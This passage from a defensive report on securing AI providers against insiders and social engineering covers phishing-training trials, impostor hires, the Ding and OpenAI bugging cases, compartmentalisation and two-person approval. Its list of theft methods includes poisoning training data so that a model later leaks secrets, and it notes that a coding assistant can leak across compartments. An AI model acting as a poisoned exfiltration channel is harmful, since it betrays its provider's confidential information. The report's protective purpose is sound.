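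In-person checks can be fooled, but IDPro, an association of identity specialists, says attackers find it much harder to repeat fraud on a large scale in the physical world. It also describes Reddit's recovery policy, under which a user who loses her password, devices and backup codes loses the account for good. An employer can't lock out an engineer forever, but it can refuse ever to recover its most powerful accounts by phone.

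These precautions take time, and the person delayed is usually a real employee with a deadline. A provider should plan for such delays. A colleague who already has access can do the urgent job, or the help desk can lend the employee a laptop that reaches only ordinary office systems. Managers should also stop judging help desk agents mainly on how fast they close calls, since an agent who is suspicious of callers will look slow by that measure.

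If Clorox's account is accurate, the help-desk agents had written instructions and ignored them. The reset tool should therefore enforce the procedure by blocking new credentials until the agent has recorded the call-back and the manager has approved the reset from her own account. A contractor's agents should have to use the same tool.

These steps are based on how attackers are known to work. Neither the advisory nor the NCSC post reports a trial comparing reset procedures, and the waiting times suggested here are a matter of judgement.

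### Urgent requests from supposed executives

The same checks apply when the caller claims to be the boss. Suppose a researcher gets a call one evening from someone who sounds like the chief executive. The caller says a partner needs a copy of the newest model before a meeting at eight the next morning, and asks the researcher not to discuss the deal with anyone because it is confidential.

If a caller who sounds like the chief executive asks a researcher to transfer model weights, the voice is weak evidence of who is calling, because attackers can now clone voices. NIST does not allow sign-in systems to identify people by voice. That rule applies to automated systems, but a tired researcher on the phone is unlikely to do better. The researcher should hang up, call the chief executive's office on the number in the directory, and tell their own manager. If the request is genuine, the chief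 executive can make it through the system that handles every other transfer of weights, where she signs in with her own passkey and others can see the request.

A message from the chief executive's real chat account is not enough either. Scattered Spider has broken into companies and then used their internal communication tools to contact employees and gain further access. A reply to a compromised account would go to the attacker.

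Few researchers will make the chief executive wait unless they already know they are allowed to. She should tell all staff in writing that she will never ask for an exception to these rules, and that nobody will be penalized for delaying a request made in her name. She then has to keep that promise even when she is in a hurry.

### Field trials of phishing training

Many companies rely on training to stop staff from falling for social engineering. The training is usually a mandatory annual course, often combined with simulated phishing emails. An employee who clicks the link in a simulated email sees a page explaining the mistake.

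Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested both at UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails in all. It randomly assigned them to five groups of about 3,950. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw general advice, an interactive lesson, or a version of either that referred to the email they had just fallen for.

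On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for the choice of email and other factors, the researchers estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 5 to 14 per cent). The effect is probably real, but small. The choice of email mattered far more, as these five examples from the trial show.

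| Subject of the simulated email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, lowest to highest of the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account problem | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Docusign document | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training made a large relative difference to how many people fell for the account email, but few did anyway. It made almost no difference to the vacation email, which nearly a third fell for. Staff who resisted one email often clicked on another. In the first month 9.7 per cent of staff clicked, and by the eighth month 56 per cent had clicked at least once.

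The result was weak partly because people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. They completed repeat sessions about as often as first ones, so fatigue alone does not explain the low rate. Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of later clicking than those who received one but did not finish it, though people who finish may already be more careful. For non-interactive pages, the odds of clicking were about 18 per cent higher for each additional page completed. This may be partly because only people who kept clicking had the chance to complete several.

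The annual course did no better. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. This comparison was not randomised, but the researchers adjusted for the email, the month and each person's earlier clicks.

Earlier trials had similar results. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues of 14,000 company employees, in which trained employees failed more often than a control group. A smaller follow-up by Lain's team found a slight benefit from training, but emails that only warned staff of the consequences of failing worked as well. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference in their own randomised trial. Many laboratory studies had more encouraging results, but their volunteers had agreed to take part and sometimes spent 15 minutes on the material, unlike hospital staff with patients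 waiting.

The San Diego trial has limits that matter to an AI provider. It covered only one health organisation. It tested emails and counted clicks, so it didn't measure how many people would have gone on to type a password, or how a help-desk agent would respond to a phone call. The control group also took the annual course, so the 1.7-point difference is the benefit of the extra lessons, not of training as a whole. Because only people who clicked saw a lesson, the trial measured a typical company programme rather than the best lesson one could design.

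HR Dive reports that, based on their results, the researchers recommended putting more effort into technical measures, including two-factor sign-in and password managers that work only on the correct site. The second factor should be phishing-resistant, for the reasons above. A password manager is useful for outside services that do not yet accept passkeys. It offers no password on a fake page because the address does not match the saved one, though a determined employee can still copy the password by hand.

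### A company of 500 people

Even much better training would leave a provider exposed, because an attacker often needs to fool only one person. If an attacker writes to 500 employees, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being fooled, the probability that at least one is fooled is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent.

Training that halved the individual rate to 0.5 per cent would reduce the attacker's chance of success to 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 91.8 per cent. The 9.5 per cent relative reduction found in the San Diego trial would reduce it to about 98.9 per cent. Getting it below 10 per cent would require an individual rate of roughly 1 in 4,700. No published trial described here showed an improvement close to that size.

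Independence is a strong assumption, because all 500 people receive the same message and a more convincing message is more likely to fool each of them. Suppose half of the attacker's messages fool nobody and the other half fool 2 per cent of recipients. The average is still 1 per cent, but a single mailing now has only about a 50 per cent chance of fooling anyone. Colleagues who warn each other lower the chance further. But an attacker whose first message fails can write another, and over four independent attempts the chance of fooling at least one person rises back to about 94 per cent.

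Halving the rate cuts the expected number of victims from five to two or three, which leaves fewer accounts to investigate and a lower chance that one belongs to someone important. But the company should still assume that an attacker will fool someone, and limit what that person can give away. Employees should have no code that an attacker could use on the real site, no power to approve a transfer of model weights on their own, and no access beyond what their jobs require.

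### Training people to report

Training may be more useful for getting employees to report an attack quickly, because keeping every attacker out requires all 500 people to resist, while raising the alarm takes only one report. The security team can then delete the message from other mailboxes, block the fake site and revoke the sessions of anyone who has already signed in there.

Email filters do not remove the need for other protections. Scott Currie, the security chief at UC San Diego Health, told HealthTech (*Out Phishing*, 2025) that his organisation receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them at the gateway. Even with a success rate of 99.9 per cent, about 15,000 potentially malicious emails could get through.

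The benefit of staff reporting depends on how many people the attacker writes to. If each recipient has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting a message, the chance of at least one report is about 96 per cent for a mailing to 30 people and about 57 per cent for a mailing to eight. The known espionage campaigns against AI companies and policy experts had fewer than ten targets each, so a reporting programme is most likely to miss them. A provider could therefore concentrate its practice exercises on the people with the most valuable access and include them in its briefings on espionage.

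There is less evidence for training people to report suspicious emails than the logic of the idea might suggest. Ho and colleagues recorded who opened each email, who clicked and how long they stayed on the lesson, but not who reported it, so their results are not evidence for or against this training. A provider can collect that evidence itself by timing the first report in each exercise and comparing teams that practised reporting with teams that did not.

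Reporting has to be easy and safe. Staff need a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages and a phone number, answered day and night, for reporting suspicious calls. Reports from people who have already clicked a phishing link are especially useful, because those people know what they typed and when. They will keep quiet if a click counts against them at their next performance review. In the San Diego trial, the employer assured staff that their results would not affect their employment. An AI provider should promise the same and extend the promise to real attacks.

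## Hiring checks, limited access and two-person approval

A button for reporting suspicious messages helps only if the employee wants to keep attackers out. An engineer copying files for a rival company will not use it, and neither will someone who got the job under another person's name.

### Four kinds of insider

Which safeguards can work against an insider depends largely on how that person becomes a threat. For example, a hiring check may expose an impostor, but it cannot identify an honest engineer who will take a bribe three years later.

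| Insider | Safeguards most likely to work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor hired under a false identity | Identity checks at interview, on delivery of equipment and at first login | A spy who applies under a real name passes them |
| Employee whom someone recruits or coerces after hiring | Repeated vetting, help for staff who report threats, limited access, two-person approval | The original background check came too early |
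| Employee acting for personal gain | Limited access, monitoring of copying, rules on second jobs | The job itself requires some access |
| Honest employee whom an attacker deceives | Phishing-resistant sign-in, safe reset procedures, two-person approval | Vetting finds nothing, because the employee has done nothing wrong |

Limiting access reduces the damage in all four cases, because it doesn't require the provider to work out who is dishonest.

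Coercion often starts small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a method in which the attacker asks an employee for a favour that seems harmless. The attacker then tells her that it was a serious and possibly illegal breach, and threatens to report her unless she continues. The threat works because she fears her employer's reaction. A provider can weaken the threat by promising help to anyone who comes forward early, and by keeping that promise the first time someone does.

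A state can also train its own people to be strong candidates for sensitive jobs, sometimes long before it picks a company to target. Such an agent may have a real name, a real degree and a clean record. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider planted agents difficult to detect and rely mainly on limiting what any one agent could reach.

### How an impostor gets a remote job

North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to 102 months in prison for helping them. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme involved 68 stolen identities and more than 300 US companies and brought in more than $17 million.

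The worker applied under the name of a real American. The employer then posted a laptop to Chapman's address, where she kept it running so the worker could operate it from abroad. The employer saw a company laptop connecting from Arizona. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home. She had also sent 49 laptops and other devices overseas, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

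A provider has three good opportunities to catch this kind of fraud.

1. Interview. A background check examines the record of the person named in the application, who really exists. It doesn't show that the candidate is that person. The provider should compare the candidate's face with a government identity document, and have someone who conducted an early interview recognise the same person later. Software can alter a face on video, so people applying for sensitive jobs should attend at least one meeting in person.
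2. Equipment delivery. The new employee should collect the laptop at an office or from a courier who checks identification. A late request to send it to a different address should trigger a new identity check.
3. First login. The employee should register her security key in front of someone who met her at the interview. The key alone proves little, because an accomplice in the house can touch it whenever the worker asks. The provider should also look for remote-control software and for unfamiliar devices plugged into the laptop, since some devices can pass the screen and keyboard over the internet without any software.

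Checking the laptop's location would not have exposed Chapman's clients, because the laptop really was in Arizona.

These workers mainly want wages, but they also get whatever access comes with the job. In another case, US prosecutors alleged in June 2025 that a conspirator abroad had used this method to access export-controlled technical data at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. An AI provider should therefore treat a fraudulent hire as an intrusion, even if the person did good work and there is no obvious sign that they took anything.

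### The Linwei Ding case

Google hired Linwei Ding under his own identity in 2019, as a software engineer working on the data centres that train and run its AI models. According to the original indictment, summarised in the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (2024), he made his first secret upload on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later, the head of a young Chinese technology company emailed him about a job as its chief technology officer.

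Ding spent almost five months in China, from October 2022 to March 2023, and took part in meetings to raise money for that company. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own AI company. Prosecutors alleged that he had copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, the last on 2 May.

He allegedly copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this evaded Google's data loss prevention system, which looks for confidential material leaving the company. The announcement does not explain why the system missed the files, but a PDF made from a note is a new file, so a system that recognises documents by their names, labels or digital fingerprints would have little to match.

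The indictment also alleges that in December 2023 Ding let another employee scan his access badge at the entrance to a Google building, so that he appeared to be working in the US while he was in China. The colleague may have thought it was a harmless favour.

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), he took more than two thousand pages between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. He downloaded the material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He faces up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and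 10 for each theft count.

The established facts are enough to show which controls failed or could not have helped, although the verdict does not settle every detail in the indictment and the badge story remains an allegation.

- The hiring check came about three years before the first upload. Even a perfect one would have found no Chinese job offer, because none existed yet.
- Ding had signed an employment agreement and a code of conduct. These can support a prosecution, but they did not deter him.
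- Automatic scanning did not stop the copying, which went on for almost a year.
- If the allegation is true, the badge log recorded a card and not the person carrying it. A provider can compare badge entries with logins, and ask questions when an employee enters a building in California while signed in from Beijing.

Google had given Ding access to confidential information about its hardware, its software platform and the AI models they supported. He needed some of this for his job as a software engineer, but he may not have needed all of it. Narrower access might have kept some of the seven categories of trade secrets from him.

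Ding's motives also show that an insider can seek personal profit and intend to help a foreign state. He wanted to get rich, but he also applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai and, according to the trial evidence, intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. The Justice Department describes him as seeking investors and official backing, rather than as an agent whom a state had placed inside Google. A provider that watches only for foreign spies approaching its staff could miss an employee who makes the first contact.

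### Photographs of a screen

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers, two sisters and the husband of one of them, in a different case involving Google and two other technology companies. According to *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), the stolen material included trade secrets about processor security and cryptography. The charges are allegations, and they do not concern AI models.

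According to the allegations, Google's security systems detected one sister sending hundreds of the company's files to a messaging platform, and Google revoked her access in August 2023. She then signed a statement that she had not shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. But copies were allegedly already on personal devices and on the other companies' laptops.

She and her husband then allegedly switched to photographing screens, and over several months they allegedly photographed hundreds that showed confidential information from Google and from the husband's employer. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work screen with her phone.

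Software on a laptop can record that someone opened a document, but not that they photographed the screen with a phone. Google's decision to revoke one woman's access also did not protect her husband's employer, because he could still open its documents.

A provider can make it riskier for staff to photograph sensitive documents by displaying the reader's name faintly across each page. The name may identify the source of a leaked picture, but it doesn't prevent photography, and a thief can leave it out by retyping the text. Unusual reading is a better early sign of theft. An engineer who opens two hundred design documents in a week may have a good reason, but a manager can ask what it is. Banning phones from a secure room works only for material that staff cannot open at home. For other material, the remaining option is to give fewer people access.

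### Why research secrets are harder to contain than weights

Someone can steal a design document by photographing a screen, but a large model is too big to steal this way. A screen of 5,000 characters can show about 2,500 bytes of a file, at two characters per byte. Copying a one-terabyte model would take 400 million photographs, or more than twelve years at one per second. The provider can also keep weights on a small number of servers and limit how fast data leaves the network.

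Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They name four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, how many people need it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. Size matters because an insight that fits in a few sentences, such as a trick for tuning a model, may be easy to remember, while a complicated training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is fairly hard to steal.

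Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. They cite the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of a transformative idea that was compact and easy to pass on.

A researcher who leaves still knows the provider's secrets, even after returning her laptop. If she has used a secret method daily for two years, she may no longer think of it as special and may share it without realising it is confidential. In a good exit interview, the provider tells her which projects remain confidential. Banning her from using any of her general skills would be unfair and probably hard to enforce.

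Stolen weights and stolen insights are also useful to different people. Anyone with enough computers can run stolen weights at once, but exploiting a stolen training method also takes data and engineers. A thief who has these may be able to use the method in every later model. Some methods lose their value within weeks, when a competitor discovers them independently, so a provider need not guard all its research forever.

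The framework lists 44 ways to obtain insights without permission. Thirty-eight come from RAND's 2024 list for weights. The six additions are:

- leaks by former employees;
- elicitation, which means drawing out information in conversation;
- surveillance from outside a building;
- surveillance from inside it;
- reading over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning training data so that a model later copies secrets out.

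Five of the six need little or no hacking. The experts consistently ranked threats involving people as the most serious. But only 20 experts took part, including three with expertise in human intelligence attacks and one in AI research, so the ranking is informed opinion, like the scores in the 2024 report.

### Dividing the secrets

A provider cannot remove knowledge from people's heads, so it can only control how much each person learns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues organise their framework around compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person can reach only what their work needs. Their five levels correspond to RAND's levels for model weights and, like RAND's, each level includes the requirements of those below it.

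| Level | How the provider divides information | Examples of measures for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special divisions; ordinary access controls | Basic account security |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it | Security training, an orderly exit process, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Named compartments, each with an access list and its own confidentiality agreement | Screening of new hires, monitoring for unusual behaviour, spot checks |
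| 4 | Separate encryption; the operating system keeps even administrators inside their compartment | Two-person access, travel rules, reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays |
| 5 | Nobody in a top compartment may belong to another | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work on protected insights |

Banks have long used compulsory holidays to control fraud. An employee who is hiding something often has to be present to keep it hidden, and a substitute may notice it.

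Suppose a new training method depends on a way of cleaning data, a change to the learning algorithm and a scheme for spreading the work across chips. If three teams each know only one part, a bribed data engineer can sell the cleaning method, which has some value to the buyer, but not the other two parts.

However, someone has to put the parts together, and the few people who can see all three become the best targets. They may include executives who have many outside meetings. Level 5 forbids this overlap in access for the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that keeping compartments separate is particularly hard in AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas across fields.

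AI tools can also undo the divisions. If a coding assistant can search the whole codebase, it may suggest one team's secret method to a programmer on another team who isn't allowed to see it. An assistant should be able to retrieve only what the person using it could open. A provider that trains an assistant on all its internal code cannot apply this rule afterwards, because the model has learned from that code.

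For a small company, level 2 is a sensible place to start. It requires managers to stop sending every result to everyone, and costs little compared with separate networks or buildings. But it depends on habits, and a team in a hurry will add people to a shared folder and forget to remove them. Reviewing the access list every three months would catch many of these mistakes.

### Five sensitivity levels for staff

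Compartments determine which information a person can reach, but a provider also has to decide how closely to check the people inside them. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues grade jobs from SenL-1 (ordinary company access) to SenL-5 (custodians who handle model weights). Because these grades apply to jobs and not to the whole laboratory, a laboratory at security level SL5 would have staff at all five grades.

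Everyone fills in a detailed disclosure form modelled on SF-86, the questionnaire for US government clearances, and the provider checks the answers against sources that a private company can lawfully access. For SenL-4 and SenL-5, the provider also interviews the employee and her references. Anyone who starts work before these checks are complete needs extra restrictions until then.

Employees have more obligations at higher levels. At SenL-1 and SenL-2, they sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. SenL-3 adds limits on second jobs and a duty to report foreign contacts. SenL-4 adds advance notice of travel and a commitment to two-person approval. SenL-5 adds special rules for custodians and restrictions that continue after they leave.

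Under rules like these, Ding would have had to disclose his Chinese job offer. Someone hiding a second job can lie on the form, but the employer then has a clear reason to act when other evidence turns up. A founder who presents his company at an investor conference also leaves public traces, which a provider could look for when it rescreens the people with the most access.

The draft calls for rescreening at intervals ranging from 18 months for SenL-1 to 13 months for SenL-5. Ding's uploads all took place within 12 months, so they could have fallen entirely between two reviews. Providers therefore need monitoring as well as periodic vetting. In the draft, monitoring ranges from occasional criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest levels to close observation of how custodians use sensitive systems.

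### Two-person approval

Even a well-vetted custodian can turn dishonest or lose control of her account. Two-person approval prevents a corrupt employee, or a thief using one employee's session, from completing a sensitive action alone. It could reasonably be required for copying weights to a new place, adding a custodian, releasing a signing key and switching off security logs. For operations on weights, Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the two people to be a SenL-5 custodian.

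Simple arithmetic shows why two-person approval helps, and why the number of authorised people matters just as much. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each person has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, whether through a bribe, a threat or a hijacked account, and that one person's compromise doesn't make another's more likely.

If each of n authorised people independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the probability that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The probability that at least two are compromised is 1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, where the last term is the chance that exactly one is.

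| Authorised people | At least one compromise in a year | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% |

In a group of 20, requiring an attacker to compromise two people instead of one cuts the attacker's chance by about 90 per cent. But 100 people under a two-person rule are more exposed, at 26.4 per cent, than 20 people without one, at 18.2 per cent. A provider should therefore reduce the number of people with access before it buys an approval system. The comparison somewhat understates the rule's benefit, because two compromised people may work for different attackers and not know about each other.

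The system can make collusion harder still by choosing the approver at random. A dishonest custodian who can choose her own approver will choose her accomplice. If the system picks from the other 19 custodians, she has a 1-in-19 chance of getting him, and every request that reaches an honest colleague may raise an alarm. NIST, whose control text the SL5 draft reprints, suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion less likely.

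#### When one deception fools both approvers

The table assumes that approvers err independently, but the same false story can fool both. Suppose an attacker's story has a 10 per cent chance of fooling any one approver. If the approvers err independently, it has a 1 per cent chance of fooling both. But if one story in ten fools everybody and the other nine fool nobody, the chance of fooling both is still 10 per cent, so the second approver adds no protection.

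In two-person approval, the same deception or pressure can easily affect both approvers. They may both receive the same message from the chief executive's stolen account, or report to the same impatient manager. An attacker who controls the approval software can also show both of them a harmless file name while the system prepares to send the model weights.

The second approver needs to check something the first did not, so that their decisions keep some independence. For a file transfer, one might confirm the business reason with the team that supposedly requested it, while the other checks the exact file and destination on a separate device. The approvers should come from different teams, and either should be free to refuse without giving the requester a reason. An approver who sees forty requests a day will soon approve them without checking, so two-person approval should cover only a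 few actions.

#### Making the rule hard to bypass

If two-person approval is only a setting, an administrator may be able to switch it off. Threshold cryptography is stronger because it splits a secret key into shares, so no single person holds the whole key. An operation needs a minimum number of shares, such as any two of five. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend threshold cryptography for the most sensitive secrets starting at level 3, and two-person access to highly sensitive insights starting at level 4.

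NIST warns organisations that use two-person approval to consider cases in which safety requires an immediate response. One employee acting alone should be able to cut off a suspicious connection or suspend an account, because those actions reduce exposure. Restoring access can wait for a second person's approval.

Two-person approval would not have prevented most of Ding's copying. His job allowed him to read the documents, and a company cannot require a second person's approval every time an engineer opens a file. The rule is suited to a small number of decisive actions, above all the export of model weights.

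### The costs of vetting and monitoring

Monitoring can detect some thefts that approval rules miss, but it also intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. NIST cites compelling evidence that some insider crimes come after a pattern of disgruntlement and workplace conflict, so it considers personnel records important. It also warns that using these records could raise significant privacy concerns, and advises involving lawyers.

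Most unhappy employees never steal anything. Suppose a provider has 2,000 staff, five of them dishonest, and a monitoring system that flags 80 per cent of the dishonest and 5 per cent of the honest. It will flag four dishonest employees and about 100 honest ones. Roughly one flagged employee in 26 is dishonest, so a flag can justify a discreet look at access records, but not an accusation. The provider should also stop managers from using these records to find out who criticised them, or staff will stop raising problems, including security problems.

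Screening by nationality is more divisive. Its supporters argue that a state can pressure citizens abroad through their relatives, and that Chinese intelligence in particular wants AI secrets. NIST's text, reprinted in the SL5 draft, lists citizenship and nationality among possible criteria for screening outside developers.

But nationality is a poor guide to whether a particular person is a risk. Nearly all foreign researchers are honest, and a state whose citizens are under suspicion can recruit someone else. Chapman, who housed the North Korean workers' laptops, was an American in Arizona. A laboratory that excluded people by nationality could also lose some of its best researchers, and treating foreign colleagues as suspects makes them less likely to report threats to their families. A fairer approach is to ask everyone at the same sensitivity level about undisclosed jobs, debts and contacts,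 and to offer protection to those with relatives at risk. The law also restricts what employers may ask and how they may use the answers.

Vetting also slows recruitment. A strong candidate with other offers may not wait for her references to be interviewed, or may not want to give an employer a form designed for intelligence and military personnel. Restricting the deepest checks to a few custodians limits this problem, which is another reason to keep that group small.

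The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues disagreed sharply about whether a particular organisation's secrets justified security measures that slow research. Neither side generally denied the need for strong security or the disruption it causes. A laboratory can make that judgement project by project. Its next training method may justify strict separation, but a benchmark it plans to publish in a month does not.

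### Whether governments should help with vetting

A company can check degrees, court records and former employers, but it generally cannot check whether a candidate has met a foreign intelligence officer. Thiergart and colleagues describe their sensitivity levels as the closest a private company can feasibly come to government clearance, but they leave open whether private vetting is enough for SL5. The government could help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

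The case for this help is strongest when the attacker is a state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies may need advice and support from their country's intelligence and security agencies at the highest security levels. It also claimed in July 2025 that no company yet met even SL3. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the US think tank IFP, includes personnel security in a national programme to protect AI systems. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among the areas where government and industry should cooperate, but the leaders they consulted did not rate it among the ten most important areas.

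The existing US security clearance system is poorly suited to AI companies. A separate RAND report explains that a US agency must sponsor each applicant, and the applicant must need classified information for official duties. A researcher does not qualify just by handling a company's unclassified weights. The system also largely excludes foreign citizens, who make up a substantial part of the AI workforce.

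Critics can also object that a government that decides who gets clearance gains influence over whom a private laboratory employs. It might favour candidates whose politics it likes, or delay approvals at a company it is in a dispute with. A rejected researcher may never see the evidence against her. These risks are greater when the government is also the laboratory's customer.

Government clearance does not guarantee loyalty either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite two spies who had passed government vetting: Ana Montes of US military intelligence, who spied out of political conviction, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who did it for money. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from insiders, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. There is no good public estimate of how many spies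 either kind of vetting stops, because undetected spies aren't counted.

Government checks limited to candidates for the few custodian jobs seem easier to defend than clearance for whole laboratories. With a candidate's consent, a provider could ask the government to warn it of any serious concern known to an agency. The provider would make the decision, and the candidate could challenge it before an independent reviewer. This would give the company some of the information it lacks without letting officials choose its researchers. The checks would still miss an agent unknown to the government, so the custodian would need a second person's approval to move the weights.

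## Protecting offices, conversations and staff

Two-person approval can stop a lone employee from exporting model weights, but it does not protect what people say in meetings. Someone who hides a microphone in the right room may learn what a provider plans to train next, what went wrong last time and whom it is negotiating with. US prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of doing this in September 2026.

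### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which summarises the criminal complaint, says OpenAI dated the installation to about 28 September and found the recorder's contents encrypted. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* reports that the company's leaders used the room for meetings and for briefing government officials, and that only executives and their assistants could book it.

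The complaint describes the device as a small microcontroller, a simple computer on a chip, with a microphone and a detachable camera sensor. Amazon listed the model for $24. OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated and said it was designed to evade detection. Both may be accurate, since cheap hardware can run carefully written software. The complaint alleges that between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account associated with the suspect's wife to ask how to build a continuous recorder, trigger it with speech, add Wi-Fi and encrypt its memory card.

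The suspect is Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and permanent US resident who joined OpenAI in July 2025. The room had no camera in late September, so no footage shows who installed the recorder. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near the room nearly a dozen times that month, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. He had also allegedly asked a workplace productivity tool where leaders and outside partners met. OpenAI said in a statement that it used its own models to study the device and trace it to an employee, but it did not explain how in that statement.

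OpenAI then put a camera in the room. On 5 October the camera recorded Alfozan entering and looking behind the television, according to the complaint. The same day, he allegedly left a bag in another room, and security staff who opened it found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* describes both events. The footage was recorded five days after OpenAI found the first recorder described in the complaint, although some later reports say it shows him planting the device.

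The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, an offense that carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

### What emerged after the arrest

Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the charge concerns a recording law, not work for a foreign government. In a filing on 18 October, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that the filing left open whether Alfozan wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both. The next day, Judge Alex Tse ordered him held as a flight risk.

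In November the prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." A prosecutor said at the hearing that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found company trade-secret material on his computer. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that the defence expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. An engineer can have confidential files for his job, so finding them on his computer does not by itself prove theft.

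Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a hearing was set for 3 December. Focal News, a small local outlet, reported in *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) that prosecutors say he recorded many meetings he did not attend and had AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

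If the claim about the recordings is true, OpenAI did not catch the operation after two days. OpenAI recovered no files from the memory card in the hidden recorder, so the recordings probably came from another device, and some may date from before 28 September. In October, OpenAI said it had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, but it did not mention conversations, so its statement does not settle whether the claim is true.

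### Which controls failed, worked or were missing

| Control | What reportedly happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on booking the room | Alfozan could not book it, but footage allegedly shows him inside | Failed to keep him out |
| Cameras elsewhere in the office | They recorded him near the room on nearly a dozen occasions; no report mentions anyone questioning him at the time | Gave evidence but no warning |
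| Limits on what the productivity tool would reveal | He allegedly asked it about leaders' meeting places, room capacities and calendars | None reported |
| Camera in the room | OpenAI added one after finding the recorder | Missing, then useful |
| Control of the television's USB port | The port was open and within reach | Apparently missing |
| Inspection of the room | Staff found the recorder about two days after its estimated installation | Worked for this device |

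A booking system doesn't physically keep anyone out of a room, and none of the reports says whether the door was locked. The Justice Department says only that OpenAI personnel found the recorder, but The Western Journal's *Saudi National Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper*, a republished wire story that cites OpenAI, says they found it during a sweep of the room. If the sweep was routine, a planned safeguard worked, but OpenAI may just have been lucky, for example if someone looked behind the television while fixing a cable.

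According to the same story, OpenAI cut off the employee's access gradually while it coordinated with the FBI. Removing all access at once would have warned him, but leaving it in place would have let him keep collecting information. A gradual cut is a sensible compromise if it starts with the most sensitive systems.

### Reception and visitors

A provider has to control who enters its offices before it can control who enters a particular room. The host should register each visitor in advance. When the visitor arrives, the receptionist checks their identification and calls the host on a number from the company directory. The visitor gets a badge that looks different from a staff badge and stops working that evening. The host stays with the visitor until they return the badge and leave.

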